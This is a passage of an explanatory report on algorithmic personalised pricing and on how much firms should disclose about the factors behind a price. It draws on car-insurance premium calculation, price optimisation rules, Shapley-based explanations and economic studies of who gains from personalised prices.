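# Algorithmic personalised pricing and whether firms should have to disclose the factors behind a price

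## Personalised prices and what can be disclosed about them

Personalised pricing means setting a price for one customer, or for a narrow group, from data about that customer. Car insurers have always done it. An insurer asks a driver for her age, address and accident record, and uses the answers to raise or lower her premium, the price of her policy. In shops, buyers and sellers commonly haggled until the 1870s, according to *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Shops mostly gave up personalised pricing when sellers began to put fixed price tags on their goods and charge every customer the same.

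Online selling has weakened that habit. Each visitor to a website sees only her own screen and leaves a record of what she looked at, where she was and what she bought. *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, reports more than 60 US bills on data-driven pricing in each of 2025 and 2026. Maryland has banned some forms of personalised pricing, while New York makes firms disclose it. Disclosure can range from a light requirement, such as one line beside a price, to a demanding one, such as the full workings of an insurer's premium.

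### What counts as a personalised price

Under dynamic pricing, everybody's price moves with supply and demand. An airline seat gets more expensive as the flight approaches, and a ride across town gets more expensive when it rains. A ride may also cost more in one district than in the next because fewer drivers are free there. None of these changes depends on who the customer is. Lawmakers themselves confuse dynamic and personalised pricing. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026) points out that Maryland's ban on personalised pricing labels the practice "dynamic pricing". The paper was written for two campaign groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America. It uses the harsher name "surveillance pricing", as the FTC did when it began to study the practice in 2024.

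Group discounts depend on who the customer is. A cinema that charges students and pensioners less uses one fact about them, advertises the discount, and lets anyone with the right card claim it. Personalised pricing differs from this in degree. Spivack describes retailers who sort customers into segments as broad as "teachers", or as narrow as new parents above a certain income who buy groceries online every month. A shopper cannot know that the narrow segment exists or that she is in it. A price aimed at that segment is personalised, and so is a price reduced by a targeted coupon. FTC staff (2025), summarising a study of pricing software, gave the hypothetical example of a pharmacy that excludes regular customers from a promotion because they would probably buy anyway. Those customers pay more than the ones who get the promotion, even though the shelf price is the same for everyone.

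Price experiments are the hardest practice for outsiders to tell apart from personalised pricing. In September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 groceries from the same store into their baskets on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, at the same time and sent in screenshots. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the newsroom More Perfect Union, reports the results from 193 usable submissions. Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price. At one store in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among the items whose prices varied, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13%.

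The price differences between Instacart shoppers probably weren't personalised pricing, although they look like it. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender and income, and, for the stores where they had asked, by how often shoppers had used Instacart. None of these factors explained who paid more. The test could have missed something, because the sample was small and Instacart may hold data that the researchers never asked for. Still, random assignment would produce this pattern, and it fits the programme's purpose, which was to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to the Associated Press report *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Fortune, 2025). Instacart stopped the tests in December 2025.

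Price experiments still matter here because they can supply data for personalised prices. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, explains that a seller can observe whether a customer bought at the price shown, but not the most she would have paid. To set an individual price, a firm collects data on its customers, fits a statistical model that links their characteristics to their decisions to buy, and uses the model to estimate the most the next customer would pay. It then usually charges less than the estimate, since an overestimate loses the sale and a competitor may undercut it. The model needs purchase decisions at different prices, and random price tests are one way to get them. The tests themselves need no personal data, so the shopper with the $4.79 eggs would have learned nothing from a rule that made firms disclose only their use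 of personal data.

Such a rule could also miss steering, where the seller keeps prices the same but changes which products a customer sees first. The travel site Orbitz, for example, steered users of Apple computers towards more expensive hotels.

### Risk and willingness to pay

Sellers can personalise prices for different reasons. Risk-based pricing varies the price with what the seller expects to spend on serving the customer. Demand-based pricing varies it with the seller's estimate of how much the customer will pay or how likely she is to shop around.

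Suppose a driver's car insurance would normally cost $600 a year (all figures here are made up). She caused an accident last year, and the insurer knows from its records that such drivers go on to cost it 40% more, so it charges her $840. The extra $240 is risk-based. Now suppose instead that her record is clean, but the insurer charges her $660 because it has worked out that people like her tend to renew without getting other quotes. The extra $60 is demand-based, because she costs the insurer no more than a driver who pays $600.

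Insurers adjust premiums for risk, as in the familiar surcharge after an accident, and for customers' willingness to pay. The industry calls the second practice price optimisation. Geoghegan and colleagues describe insurers who use hundreds or thousands of data points per customer to estimate who will accept an increase without looking elsewhere. One version, price walking, raises the premiums of customers who renew year after year beyond what their risk explains.

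Some definitions of personalised pricing leave out prices based on risk. Gonzaga's covers only prices that rise with willingness to pay, so it excludes a premium based solely on accident risk. That suits an economist studying price discrimination, but it is awkward for a debate about disclosure, because applying the definition requires already knowing why a price is high. The driver who pays $660 doesn't know why, and may well assume that she is a bad risk.

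She also can't always work it out from the data the insurer used. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by the Consumer Federation of America that drivers with perfect records but poor credit paid 115% more for car insurance than similar drivers with excellent credit. They treat this as a charge unrelated to risk. Insurers answer that such data does track risk, though campaigners say they don't share enough of it for anyone to check. An address can likewise indicate both the risk from theft and traffic and how much competition a firm faces. The office supplies chain Staples charged more in some low-income neighbourhoods, apparently because shoppers there had fewer rival stores. A firm could use the same variable for either purpose, or for both at once.

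### Five levels of disclosure, three audiences

The least a firm can disclose is a label, a short notice that it has personalised the price. It can go further and name the types of data it used, such as purchase history or location, or list the exact variables. It can also give the weight of each variable. In insurance, this weight is the relativity, the number by which a factor multiplies the premium. The most specific disclosure shows which facts about an individual customer changed her price and by how much. A reasons notice is a version of this that may leave out the amounts.

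Each of these could go to the customer, to a regulator, or to the public at large, which includes the firm's rivals. For the driver with the accident and the $840 premium, the combinations look roughly like this:

| What the insurer discloses | What the driver would learn | What a regulator would gain | What the public, rivals included, would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fact (a label) | Her premium depends on data about her | A count of the firms that personalise | The same count |
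| 2. Types of data | The insurer used her driving record, address and credit history | A first check for types of data that the law forbids | A way to compare firms by the data they use |
| 3. List of variables | Accidents in the past five years, postcode, credit score and yearly mileage all count | A starting point for finding proxies, permitted variables that stand in for forbidden ones | Ideas for variables that rivals do not yet use |
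| 4. Weights | An accident multiplies a premium by 1.40 | A way to test each weight against actual claims | Much of what a rival needs to copy the prices |
| 5. Reasons and amounts for one customer | Without the accident she would pay $600 | Evidence on one complaint | Little, unless customers pool their notices |

A label is of very little use to this driver, who already knew that insurers set different prices for different customers, but it would be news to someone buying milk. The Federal Trade Commission's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) is based on this difference in what people expect.

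Types of data can be so broad that naming them tells customers almost nothing. "Purchase history" might mean last week's order or ten years of card records. Gonzaga sorts personal data into what customers volunteer (a date of birth), what firms observe (an IP address, the speed of a click) and what firms infer from the other two (income, health, loyalty). A firm that named only the volunteered data could answer truthfully and still omit most of the data that mattered.

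A duty to list the variables behind a price has a loophole, because a variable may itself be a score. FTC staff found that some retailers gauge a shopper's "loyalty" from how often she visits and how much she has spent. An insurer that listed "loyalty score" as a variable would comply with the duty, but the driver still would not know what went into the score or whether a high score raised or lowered her premium.

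If a firm uses a simple formula, disclosing its weights shows whether each factor raises or lowers the price, and by how much. In a more complicated model, the effect of an accident may depend on the driver's age and mileage, so no single number is the weight of an accident. The firm can avoid this difficulty by giving each driver the reasons for her own price and the amount each one contributed, because it then has to explain only one price. However, the driver cannot tell from this whether her neighbour got the same treatment.

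None of the five levels automatically covers the purpose. The driver could have the full list of variables and still not know which measure her risk and which measure her patience. A duty to state the basis of a price, which the FTC has proposed alongside disclosure of the types of data, would therefore give her information that a longer list would not.

A law could require firms to disclose different levels of detail to different audiences. For example, firms might have to give the regulator every weight and give customers reasons for their prices, without having to publish anything. US insurers already give regulators rate filings containing the factors, the relativities and the data behind them. For its own study, the FTC used its legal powers to demand documents from pricing firms, including lists of their clients, but published only aggregated or anonymised information to protect trade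 secrets.

### How common the practice is

Firms certainly personalise prices in insurance and lending, but the evidence elsewhere is patchy. The White House Council of Economic Advisers reported in *The Economics of Big Data and Differential Pricing* (2015) that price experiments and steering were common on some websites, but that cases of personalised prices remained limited. A 2014 study with 300 participants had found steering or individual prices on nine of sixteen retail and travel sites. In 2018, Gonzaga still found few reported cases. He suggested that firms might be avoiding personalised prices for fear of angering customers, or using them quietly for the same reason.

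The FTC tried to overcome this by asking the suppliers. In July 2024 it sent orders to eight intermediaries, companies that sell pricing software or advice to other firms. In January 2025 its staff published initial findings from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Together the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos. Their tools could use a shopper's location, past purchases, mouse movements and abandoned baskets. Several firms advertised gains, typically revenue growth of 2% to 5%.

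The count of 250 clients is weak evidence that the practice is common, though Geoghegan and colleagues cite it as a reason to think so. Some of the tools set one price for a whole store from total sales, some of the clients sell only to other businesses, and several of the intermediaries denied that their products set individual prices. Most of the staff's striking examples, such as a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers first, are hypothetical. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out firms that build their own pricing software. The findings establish that the tools are on sale to a wide range of shops, but not how many shops use them on individuals.

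The study made no further public progress. The commissioners had voted 3–2 to release the findings, and Ferguson, who dissented, argued that staff should have finished the work first. The FTC, under new leadership, then cancelled the public comment period. The agency wrote in its August 2026 proposal that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood".

Outside tests alone are unlikely to show why a firm charges a particular price, because testers see only the prices and have to guess at the reasons. When Consumer Reports had dozens of people request the same Uber or Lyft trip within seconds of each other, they got different fares. The companies attributed the differences to market conditions, and nobody outside could prove otherwise. The Washington Post is a rare case where outsiders didn't have to guess, because New York law required it to tell readers that it used their personal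 data to set their subscription prices.

Even a label saying only that a price is personalised can reveal personalised pricing that years of testing had missed. It is less clear whether the label helps the customer who sees it, and more detailed disclosure would be useful to rivals as well as to customers. The question for lawmakers is therefore how much firms should have to disclose, and to whom.

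## How an insurer turns personal data into a premium

What an insurer can disclose about a premium depends on how it calculated it. A car insurer collects data about a driver and uses past claims to estimate what drivers like her will cost. It expresses the estimate as a base rate multiplied by a number, called a relativity, for each rating factor, and allows for its expenses and a profit margin. In some markets, it then adjusts the premium according to how likely she is to choose another insurer. US states and Britain restrict different parts of this calculation.

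### The data

The driver states her age, address and car on the application form, along with how far she drives and who else uses the car. The insurer checks her answers against outside records, such as the violations on file at a state's motor vehicle department and shared industry databases of past claims. It may also hold much more data about her. British home and motor insurers used from under 50 to over 400 factors in their pricing models, according to *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), an interim report by the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator. The inputs included a customer's browser type, the time of day she bought and her history of credit searches.

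In most US states, credit history has a large effect on the price. Insurers use a credit-based insurance score, which draws on parts of that history to predict whether a person will make a claim, whereas an ordinary credit score predicts whether they will repay a loan. The scoring company FICO introduced these insurance scores in the early 1990s. FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers use them where the law allows, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the US state regulators' association.

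The Consumer Federation of America (2023) found that drivers with poor credit pay 115% more than drivers with excellent credit and 44% more than drivers with fair credit. If excellent credit has a relativity of 1.00, fair credit has one of about 1.49 and poor credit 2.15. Because a relativity multiplies the premium, poor credit adds more dollars where insurance is already expensive. It adds $575 to a $500 premium and $1,150 to a $1,000 one. In expensive urban areas, the Federation often found gaps of more than a thousand dollars between neighbours.

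Telematics replaces some of these indirect signs with a record of the driving itself, from a phone app or a device in the car. The simplest version uses only distance. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025), a textbook for actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, describes policies that charge by the mile. At a hypothetical rate of six cents a mile, a driver who covers 5,000 miles a year pays $300 and one who covers 10,000 pays $600. Other versions also record when and how a customer drives, and may lead her to drive differently.

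Lawmakers restrict this stage more visibly than any other, by banning particular inputs. US insurers may not use race or religion, and European insurers, including British ones, may not use gender. Rules on credit vary by state. The Consumer Federation of America counted three states that kept it out of car premiums altogether (California, Hawaii and Massachusetts), while the NAIC's list, last updated in January 2024, adds Maryland, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon and Utah. The lists probably differ partly because some bans cover only some uses. Michigan forbids insurers to set rates by credit score but lets them use it to decide which instalment plans to offer, according to the Miami Herald. Washington's commissioner ordered a three-year ban in 2022, but a state court overturned it before it took effect.

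California restricts the factors insurers may use more tightly than most states do. In September 2026 its insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed barring marital status from auto rates as well (Insurance Journal, *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates*, 2026). In July the state's legislature was still considering a bill to let insurers offer discounts for good driving recorded by telematics (Insurance Journal, *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature*, 2026).

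### From past claims to relativities

The insurer next estimates how often drivers of each kind claim and how much a claim costs. Multiplying the two gives the expected cost of claims. Suppose that 5% of ordinary drivers claim in a year and the average claim is $7,000. Claims then cost an average of $350 per ordinary driver. The insurer adds, say, $110 for expenses and $40 for profit, and gets a base rate of $500.

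A relativity can combine a factor's effects on how often drivers claim and how much each claim costs. City drivers might crash 25% more often than others but at lower speeds, so each claim costs 4% less. The relativity for a city address is then 1.25 × 0.96, or 1.20.

Insurers once worked out relativities by comparing claims one factor at a time. That went wrong whenever factors were linked. Young drivers tend to have older cars, so older cars looked dangerous, largely because of who was driving them. From the late 1990s US insurers moved to generalised linear models (GLMs), which estimate the effects of all the factors together. A GLM for pricing typically has this form:

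ln(expected claims) = b₀ + b(area) + b(credit) + b(mileage)

The model estimates each coefficient *b* from past claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so every *b* becomes a relativity. A coefficient of 0.182 for an area, for example, becomes a relativity of 1.20. The insurer can print the whole model as a set of tables, one for each factor, from which a clerk could work out any customer's premium by hand. Regulators welcomed GLMs partly because they could read the coefficients. The method is still standard, and in 2025 the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, issued a revised edition of its guide to building such tables, *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2025).

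Even these tables can get long, since there are over 30,000 five-digit US ZIP codes. Chalk and colleagues suggest sorting the codes into 100 groups and giving each group a relativity. In their example, the relativities run from 0.379 to 1.851 in steps of about 1.6%. If an insurer told a customer she was in group 56, she would learn nothing useful unless it also disclosed the tables.

Insurers can depart from the indicated relativity, which is the figure the claims data support, after considering competitors, the law and how many customers a sudden change would drive away. The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) explains that nearly all US states prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Under the NAIC's model laws, a price difference is unfairly discriminatory if it doesn't reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. These rules limit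 both the relativities and the profit margin. British regulators don't approve premiums in advance, and the Financial Conduct Authority found that only one firm in its sample applied the same margin to all its customers.

If an insurer drops a banned factor, such as credit score, from its model and fits it again, factors that correlate with credit, such as age, take over some of its effect. Chalk and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, which is to fit the model with credit included and then leave the credit relativity out of the final tables. The insurer must then change the base rate too. Suppose the relativity is 2 for men and 1 for women, and the insurer has equal numbers of both. If it removed the sex relativity and charged everyone the old base rate, it would collect a third too little, so it has to raise the base rate by half.

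### Why one driver's premium rose

This example covers two years for a hypothetical driver. She lives in a fairly expensive area, has a middling credit score and doesn't drive much. Her base rate is $500.

| | This year | Next year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | $500 | $500 | none |
| Area | 1.20 | 1.32 | × 1.10 |
| Credit score | 1.25 | 1.50 | × 1.20 |
| Low mileage | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |
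| Premium | $675 | $891 | + $216 |

She asks the insurer how much of the $216 is due to her area. The answer depends on which factor the insurer changes first, even though the formula and the data stay the same. If it changes the area first and leaves her credit relativity at 1.25, her premium rises from $675 to $742.50, so the area accounts for $67.50. If it changes her credit first, the premium rises to $810, and the new area relativity then adds $81.00.

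| Order of the changes | Area's share | Credit's share |
|---|---|---|
| Area first | $67.50 | $148.50 |
| Credit first | $81.00 | $135.00 |
| Average of both orders | $74.25 | $141.75 |

The two answers differ by $13.50, the extra cost of having both increases at once, which doesn't belong to either factor alone. Averaging the answers from the two orders splits this amount equally between the factors. The result is each factor's Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. With more factors, a factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every possible order. Three factors have six orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, though there are shortcuts when the factors are simply multiplied together.

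Unlike other reasonable methods, the Shapley value always produces shares that add up to the total. Another method is to calculate what the driver would save if one of her old relativities came back. She would save $148.50 with her old credit relativity, or $81.00 with her old area relativity instead. Together those savings come to $229.50, which is more than the whole increase. A regulator that wanted firms to put dollar amounts in reasons notices would have to specify the method, or two insurers with identical formulas could give customers different figures.

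It would also have to specify the starting point. The $74.25 is measured from last year's premium. If the starting point is instead the $500 base rate, the area accounts for $189.33 of her $891 premium, again averaging over all orders. Both figures are correct, but a customer who saw only the larger one might think her area had just become much more expensive.

An insurer could avoid these choices by reporting multipliers instead of dollars. It could say that the area raised her premium by 10% and credit raised it by 20%, which is true whatever order the factors are applied in. But many people would find it confusing that 10% and 20% compound to 32%, and rivals would find the multipliers more useful than the dollar amounts.

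None of these methods shows why a relativity changed. A driver's location relativity may have changed because she moved or because the insurer revised its table after thefts rose on her street. Her credit relativity may have risen because she missed a payment, which she can do something about, or because the insurer now charges more for the same score. A notice listing "location" and "credit history" would not show which of these causes applied.

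### The adjustment for demand

So far the premium reflects only expected costs. Suppose the insurer also estimates that this driver will renew even if the price goes up, and multiplies her premium by 1.08. She now pays $962.28, which is $71.28 more. A notice that listed only her area and credit score would be accurate, but it would leave out the reason for about a quarter of the total rise of $287.28. It could also lead her to spend the year repairing her credit when she could have got part of the money back by asking for another quote.

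Britain's Financial Conduct Authority read insurers' renewal letters and found that some gave reasons for a higher price, such as rising costs or a change in tax. None of the letters mentioned reasons related to the insurer's own pricing strategy, such as the end of an introductory discount.

Insurers estimate demand with models similar to those they use for claims. A retention model uses past renewal offers, including the price change and whether each customer accepted, to predict how likely a customer is to renew at a given price. A conversion model does the same for new quotes. Firms keep the models up to date by continually testing small price changes. They may also estimate what a customer will bring in over several years, including add-ons and interest on instalments. On that basis, selling a first policy below cost can be profitable if the insurer raises the price at later renewals,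 a practice known as price walking.

The British study also found that some insurers used age, the number of children in a family and whether a home has a smoke detector both to predict claims and to set the margin. To show a customer how much each use added to the premium, the insurer would have to disclose the price before and after the demand adjustment.

Even that depends on the adjustment being a separate step. The NAIC's white paper describes three versions of price optimisation. An insurer can add a new factor based on demand, like the 1.08 here. It can set each customer's price individually from her cost and demand, without tables. Or it can adjust the relativities already in its tables, which the industry calls ratebook optimisation. The insurer could then raise the area relativity from 1.32 to about 1.43 and charge the driver almost the same $962. The notice would now include the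 $71.28, but it would be listed under "area".

Insurers defend ratebook optimisation by arguing that two customers with the same risk profile still pay the same. They also argue that they have always used judgement to depart from indicated rates, and that software makes those departures more precise. Insurers did make such adjustments in the past, but they were broad, often covering a whole territory. A model can make them for much smaller groups, chosen because their members tend not to shop around. Insurers also say that optimisation protects customers from sudden increases. The Consumer Federation of America replied that insurers have long been able to choose a rate below the indicated one without modelling demand, and little in the white paper contradicts this.

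US regulators have mostly sided with the critics. Maryland prohibited price optimisation in October 2014, and by November 2015 thirteen more states and the District of Columbia had issued bulletins or policies on it. The NAIC task force that wrote the white paper recommended that customers with the same risk profile pay the same for the same cover, apart from temporary limits on increases. It considered pricing unfairly discriminatory if it was based on a customer's sensitivity to price, tendency to shop around or complain, or individual likelihood of leaving.

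Compliance with the bans is hard to check. In a 2013 survey of 73 North American insurers by the software company Earnix, 45% of the large ones said they used some form of price optimisation, but state regulators reported few rate filings that mentioned it. The task force also allowed insurers to choose a rate between the current and indicated rates if they had cost-based reasons. For the driver, that means a credit relativity between 1.25 and 1.50, or a premium from $742.50 to $891. An insurer could use a demand model to pick a point in that range, and the filing would look the same as one based on judgement.

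Regulators are still issuing warnings. In September 2026 Texas reminded insurers that the practice was illegal, and its commissioner, Amanda Crawford, said that insurance "is about pricing risk, not pricing the customer" (Texas Department of Insurance, *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing*, 2026). The Office of the Texas Governor promised action against companies that broke the rule, and the Consumer Federation of America urged other states to do the same. Rabb's *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (2026) reports that West Virginia's commissioner gave a similar warning soon afterwards but hasn't explained what prompted it. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that insurers are breaking the rules, though they suggest that regulators can't easily tell.

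Britain's rules are looser. Since January 2022, insurers there have had to offer renewing home and motor customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would get. They can't charge the driver 8% extra for staying, but they can still vary their margins between customers for other reasons.

### What machine learning does to a factor

The arithmetic above works because each factor has its own relativity, but many machine-learning models have no such number. A gradient boosting machine, a common choice for pricing, adds up the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits such as "under 25?" and "more than 8,000 miles?". Chalk and colleagues built one from 1,000 trees, using public data on aircraft accidents, and called the model "close to impossible to explain". Their GLM's predictions were about 10% worse.

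In the aircraft example, one input was how many aircraft the owner had registered. In the GLM, going from one to ten multiplied the predicted accident rate by 1.107 for every owner. In the boosted model, the average factor was almost identical, at 1.104, but the individual factors ranged from 1.17 to 1.73 for the first five aircraft that Chalk and colleagues list. The average was lower than any of these because it gives more weight to aircraft with high predicted risk, and the effect was small for those.

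Differences like these come from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the values of others. A car insurer with such a model could truthfully say that living in an expensive area adds 10% to the premium on average, even if it adds 40% for a particular driver. A GLM can include interactions too, but the actuary has to add each one individually, and each gets its own table.

Insurers can use both kinds of model. Chalk and colleagues prefer tables and use the boosted model as a check, to find effects that the GLM has missed and add them by hand. They say many regulators also prefer tables. The boosted model is also more likely to treat chance patterns in old claims as real, which can lead to errors that matter to customers. US regulators have generally not written separate pricing standards for boosted models. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26*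 (2026), for example, reminds insurers that decisions made with artificial intelligence must obey existing laws on unfair discrimination.

More often, the complexity is in how a single factor is built. Chalk and colleagues describe how an insurer can build a credit score in stages. It fits a GLM without any credit data, fits a second model that uses credit data to predict the GLM's errors, and then adds the result to the GLM as one new factor. The second model can be of any type, but the finished tables still look simple, with one row for each band of credit score.

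Insurers also buy scores from vendors and may not know what goes into them. A home insurer might buy a score for the condition of a roof, based on aerial images. If the vendor updates its model, the score and the premium can change even though the house and the insurer's tables have not. Data on simple facts can also change with the source. Chalk and colleagues mention a home insurer that took the number of storeys first from agents, then from public records and later from satellite images. A customer whose notice listed "number of storeys" would not learn from it that a new supplier had counted differently.

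### Explaining one premium

Actuaries have several methods for understanding complex models, but most describe the model as a whole. Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on an input by shuffling that input among customers and seeing how much worse the predictions get. In Chalk and colleagues' small example, claims depend on age and not on height, so shuffling age ruins the predictions and shuffling height changes nothing. This is a good way to rank inputs for a regulator, but it doesn't help a customer understand her premium, because an input that hardly matters across a million policies can decide the price of hers.

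Partial dependence sets one input to the same value for every customer, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. The 1.104 for aircraft came from this method. Chalk and colleagues warn that such an average can be "very misleading" about any one policy. Both methods also create impossible cases when inputs are linked. For example, shuffling engine types among aircraft produces jets with the horsepower figures of propeller planes, and the model's predictions for those aircraft mean little.

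The usual tool for explaining a single premium is SHAP, which applies Shapley's averaging to machine-learning models. It starts from the average prediction for a reference group, switches to the customer's own data one input at a time, and averages each input's effect over many orders of switching. The amounts add up exactly to the difference between the customer's prediction and the average, which makes SHAP look more definitive than it is. The result depends on the reference group, just as the invented driver's area accounted for $74.25 or $189.33. Common versions also fill in missing inputs from other customers' records, so they can run the model on a 19-year-old with 30 years' driving experience. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the split between them can depend on which one the model uses.

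A counterfactual explanation is easier to understand because it gives the premium the customer would have had with one thing changed, and it needs no reference group or averaging. But it can describe a change that nobody could make without changing other things too. If a driver moved to a cheaper area, her mileage would probably change as well, and perhaps her insurer's estimate of how likely she is to switch insurers.

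Linked inputs make individual relativities hard to interpret, even in a fully readable formula. Chalk and colleagues give a small Cessna aircraft eight relativities, including 1.69 for its weight class and 0.41 for its single engine. Weight, engines and seats go together, so the model can load too much onto one and correct for it with another. The 0.41 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that having one engine makes a plane much safer. Multiplied together, the eight numbers come to 1.37, which Chalk and colleagues consider easier to interpret than its parts. For car insurance, this is an argument for a notice that gives one figure for the car and one for the driver's record, even if the insurer could list fifty relativities.

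The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner gets hundreds of calls a year from customers whose premiums have gone up. When it consulted insurers, it learned that some didn't know the specific reasons for a customer's increase, because their formulas were too complex or their computer systems couldn't identify them. The state has given insurers until June 2027 to be able to name the main factors behind any rise of 10% or more. Its examples include location, credit history, miles driven and marital status, but not how likely the customer is to shop around.

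## Who gains and who loses when prices are personalised

An insurer that charges a driver more because she seldom shops around leaves her worse off, but the same pricing method may make cover cheaper for someone else. Economists measure a customer's gain from a purchase as the most she would have paid minus what she did pay, and they call the total across all customers consumer surplus. Demand-based pricing can shrink this total, enlarge it or shift gains from one customer to another. Risk-based pricing raises the separate question of how far safe customers should help to pay for risky ones.

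### A seller without rivals

Suppose three customers value a product at $10, $7 and $4. Each unit costs the seller $2, and no other firm sells anything like it. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, its most profitable choice is $7. Two customers buy, the seller makes $10, and the customer who would have paid $10 gains $3. The third customer doesn't buy, although she would have paid $2 more than the seller's cost.

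A seller that knew all three valuations would charge $10, $7 and $4. Everybody would then buy and the total gain would rise from $13 to $15, but the seller would keep all of it. The results are less predictable if the seller can recognise only one of the three:

| Whom the seller can recognise | Prices | Profit | Customers' gain | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $7 for all | $10 | $3 | 2 |
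| The $4 customer | $4 for her, $7 for the others | $12 | $3 | 3 |
| The $10 customer | $10 for her, $7 for the others | $13 | $0 | 2 |
| All three | $10, $7 and $4 | $15 | $0 | 3 |

If the seller recognises the $4 customer, perhaps from a student card, she can afford to buy and the other customers pay no more. If it recognises the $10 customer, the only effect on customers is that she loses the $3 she would have saved. The seller uses one fact about one person in both cases, so the amount of data a firm uses is a poor guide to the harm it does.

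Lawmakers could limit how much prices vary instead of limiting the data firms use. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) models a monopolist that knows what each customer would pay, and caps the gap between its highest and lowest prices. For common patterns of demand, a tighter cap leaves customers better off and the seller worse off, but reduces their combined gains. With the three customers and a cap of $2, for example, the seller does best to charge $9 and $7 and drop the third customer. Its profit falls from $15 to $12. Customers gain $1 of that $3, and the other $2 is lost because the third customer is no longer served.

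Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalised prices on real buyers. In 2015 they worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs, and offered 7,867 prospective customers a monthly subscription at one of ten random prices from $19 to $399. Doubling the usual price of $99 cut sign-ups by only a quarter. Dubé and Misra then estimated how the response to price varied with details each business gave when it registered, such as its state, its type and the benefits it gave its staff.

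The most profitable single price was $327. The personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. Compared with the single price, they raised expected profit by 19% and cut the customers' total gain by 25%. Even so, 63% of the customers would have paid less. The rest would have lost much more per customer than the others gained. They also tended to be larger, with about 20 employees against 10 for the others, so a regulator who gave extra weight to the worst-off customers could prefer the personalised prices.

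The 25% is the least certain of these figures. About a quarter of the personalised prices were above $399, the highest price anyone had been offered, so the model's estimates of how buyers would respond to them were extrapolations. ZipRecruiter's managers wouldn't go above $499, and with that cap the customers' loss shrank to 2% while profit rose by 8%. A second experiment, on 5,315 small firms, supports the capped version. Personalised prices brought in $41.59 per prospect, against $37.79 at a single price of $249. If the two methods were equal, chance would produce a gap that big about 7% of the time.

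Dubé and Misra also simulated limits on the data by letting the firm use only some of its six groups of facts. In every combination, customers as a whole were worse off than at the best single price. In several, they were even worse off than when the firm used all six groups. A law that barred firms from using some variables could therefore hurt the people it was meant to protect.

All these comparisons start from a single price of $327, which ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every personalised price was higher than the $99 its customers were paying. Dubé and Misra defend their baseline by arguing that the company would eventually have discovered that it could charge more. It did raise its price to $249 soon after the first experiment. But measured against $249, the capped personalised prices reduced customers' gain by 11%, compared with 2% when measured against $327.

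The baseline matters just as much in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Liftago, a Prague taxi app on which nearby drivers bid for each trip and the passenger picks an offer, weighing the fare against the wait. From 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids, they estimated how much individual passengers would pay to wait less. The average was $13.21 an hour, and the most impatient quarter of passengers valued their time about 3.5 times as highly as the most patient quarter. The researchers then simulated what would happen if Liftago set the fares itself.

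Replacing the auction with uniform fares set by the platform, without any personal data, cut passengers' gain by 36% and drivers' profits by 74%. Personalising those fares took only another 2.5% from passengers and raised the total gain of passengers, drivers and platform by 5.2%. Most passengers (62.5%) were better off with personalised fares than with the platform's uniform ones. These fares were simulated, but the first loss to passengers was more than ten times the second, so the ranking is hard to dismiss. A ban on personalised pricing would not have prevented the larger loss.

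Liftago could also offer everyone a faster car at a higher price, without using personal data. Impatient passengers would choose to pay more. Liftago would get about two-thirds of the extra profit it could make by knowing how much each passenger minded waiting, and passengers would benefit.

### What rivals change

ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from competitors, and Liftago was by far the largest app of its kind in Prague. Competition can reverse the result. Two bakeries at opposite ends of a street provide an example. Customers live evenly along the street, and each would pay $10 to avoid walking its whole length. If each bakery must charge everyone the same price, both charge $10 above cost. If they can set a price for each customer, they compete for each one separately. Someone who lives a quarter of the way along prefers the nearer bakery by $5. The farther one will cut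 its price to cost to win her, so the nearer one can charge her at most $5 above cost. Customers in the middle pay a price equal to cost, and only those at the ends still pay $10 above it. Every customer pays the same or less than under uniform pricing, and both bakeries earn less.

Thisse and Vives published this result in 1988, and for years economists built on it. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, asked how general it is. Their model allows any number of firms, and customers differ in how much they value each firm's product. They compared a market in which each firm charges all its customers the same price with one in which every firm knows every customer's valuations.

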